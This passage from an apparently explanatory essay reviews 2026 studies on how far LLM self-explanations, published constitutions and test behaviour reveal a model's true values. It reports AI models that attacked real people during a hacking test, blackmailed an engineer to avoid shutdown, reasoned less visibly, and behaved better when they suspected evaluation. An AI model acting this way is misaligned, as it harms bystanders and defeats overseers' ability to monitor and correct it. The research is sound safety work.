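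*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. The training also made them substantially better at predicting whether their answer would change if the prompt didn't include a hint. A model could improve in this way by learning general rules about when hints matter, without observing its own workings.

A self-explanation can also go out of date when further training changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether this happens by training a model on explanations of its original behaviour, which also changes that behaviour slightly. After the training, the model's explanations fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, even though the training examples described the old behaviour.

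Explanations that look more convincing can be less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the text in a way that should reverse it. Larger models were better at finding edits that reversed their decisions. But when the researchers guided the models with rationales, the edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, and they reversed the decisions less reliably.

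*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a prediction test to show what a person learns, which none of these measures does. People and language-model judges see a question and a model's answer, then predict how the same model will answer a related question. The researchers compare accuracy with and without the model's explanation to separate what the explanation adds from what a judge could work out from the answer alone.

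These four studies concern a model's reasons for particular answers rather than its general preferences. A user who learns that a hint influenced one answer still doesn't know whether the model would put honesty before politeness. To test a model's general description of itself in the same way, researchers would have to ask it which it puts first, show people its reply, and have them predict what the model does when the two conflict.

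An investigation of a security incident shows how such a prediction could fail. During a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, simulated the situation. The model frequently carried out the attack even in versions where it answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. A supervisor who relied on the model's answer would probably have expected it not to attack.

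Supervisors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore be a less complete account of how it reached a decision.

### Published statements of what a model should want

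Some developers publish the objective they intend their model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. For a user, it is like a label listing the delivery robot's weights, except that it describes what the manufacturer intended. It correctly explains the model's objective only to the extent that training succeeded, and Anthropic warns in the document that Claude might not always live up to it.

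Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to make training succeed. Their tests placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved. Amounts of data are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

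| Training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with good ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with good ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good, but they behaved differently in less familiar situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although its training data was much smaller and looked nothing like the test. A user who saw only the test results would have thought both models had learned the intended values.

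The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a scenario designed to elicit it, and the researchers expect more data to reduce it further. Still, someone who had read the constitution and predicted that this model would never blackmail anyone would have been wrong about one time in five in that scenario.

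How the model behaves may also depend on the role it is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, a document about Claude's character may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another name.

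They also warn that a model may memorize the constitution without adopting its values. Self-description would then be especially misleading, because the model could describe its values in exactly the same words as a model that acted on them. A user could not tell the two apart by comparing their answers with the constitution.

Published documents can nevertheless affect what a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended behaviour, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which statement the earlier documents discussed. Many objectives fit the same examples, just as many fit what an onlooker sees the delivery robot do, and the documents helped determine which one the model learned.

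It is unclear how far these results extend. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some training data carried over to new situations, while the effects of other data did not. But users can't tell from the constitution which of its passages Claude has learned to follow in a wide range of situations.

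### Examples from a model that suspects a test

Watching a model's behavior is the obvious way to check what it has been trained to want, but this is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien explains that such a model may appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or evasive. An honest model always reports its own mistakes, and an evasive one hides half of them. The user then sees the model report five mistakes in a row. An evasive model would do this only about 3% of the time, so the Bayesian rule raises the probability that the model is honest from 50% to 97%.

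Now suppose an evasive model suspects a test in 90% of these situations and reports its mistake whenever it does. It would report 95% of its mistakes in these situations, with a 77% chance of reporting all five. The same five examples would then raise the probability of honesty only to 56%. Honest and evasive models behave almost the same way in such tests, just as a car on the empty highway drives the same way whatever its weights are.

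AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and under the constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic used tools that inspect the model's internal activity, and a judge model rated whether this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic reports that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much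 the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that believes its situation isn't real could behave either worse or better than usual. In the simulations of the security incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
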